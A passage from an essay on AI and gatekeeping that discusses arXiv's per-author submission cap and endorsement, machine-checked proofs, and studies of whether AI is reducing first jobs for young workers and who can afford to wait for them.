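The monthly limit is much easier on newcomers, since it constrains a professor who submits for a large group but not someone with one paper a year. The biologist and open-science advocate Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to volunteers' available hours, when AI now lets people get from a question to a result in days. That is a fair complaint about the scientific record, but it mostly concerns people who already publish a lot.

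The limit hasn't reduced the total. ArXiv received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). With a limit of two each, at least 21,000 people must have submitted papers, so the surge doesn't come from a few authors submitting in bulk. If moderators are still overwhelmed, they may be tempted to tighten endorsement rules.

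In some fields, gatekeepers could judge the work and ignore who sent it. A mathematician's endorsement partly substitutes for checking the proof, so an archive could accept an unknown author whose proof had been checked by the Lean software. Someone would still have to decide whether the theorem was worth proving. Most science and nearly all art have no comparable software for checking work.

### First jobs

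A first job gives a person training and the track record that later employers look for. The evidence is mixed on whether AI is reducing the number of first jobs.

Hosseini and Lichtinger attribute the drop in junior staff at American firms that adopted generative AI to slower hiring, with few extra layoffs. The drop was largest among graduates of mid-ranked universities and smaller among graduates of elite and low-ranked ones. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in American payroll records that, in the occupations where AI can do most, employment fell among people aged 22 to 25 but held steady or grew among older workers. Danish records, however, show almost no effect on jobs or pay.

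The results may be compatible because they measure different things. Suppose 100 firms employ ten juniors each, and 20 of them adopt AI and cut two junior jobs each. If the other firms hire 30 of the 40 people who would have had those jobs, the adopters end up with 23% fewer juniors per firm than the rest, but the total falls by only 1%. Similarly, young people who can't find work as programmers may take jobs in occupations where AI does less, which would reduce youth employment in programming but not nationally.

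For latent talent, the kind of job matters as well as the number of jobs. Someone who would have become a junior programmer but now works in a shop is still employed, but isn't being paid to learn programming. The studies also used data from 2025 or earlier, before AI agents could finish a day of skilled work, so they may understate what is happening now.

AI gives firms a reason to cut beginners first. Suppose a beginner costs $50,000 a year and does $45,000 worth of work while learning. A firm may accept the $5,000 loss to get a trained employee later. If AI can do $20,000 of that work for almost nothing, the beginner adds only $25,000 and the loss grows to $25,000. The firm would then do better to hire someone another employer has trained, but if every firm does this, no one trains beginners.

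AI can also make beginners productive sooner, which gives firms more reason to hire them. New customer-support agents with an AI assistant, for example, got up to speed in two months instead of eight or more. If a firm expects to lose money on a beginner for only two months, a bad hire costs it less, so it has less reason to avoid beginners or insist on a credential. This applies only in jobs where the firm still needs a person once AI can do the routine part.

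If first jobs become scarce, people from richer families will find it easier to wait for one. They can afford an unpaid internship or another degree, and their parents may know someone who is hiring. A beginner without that support can build something with AI and show it to an employer, but the employer then has to work out how much of it the beginner did.
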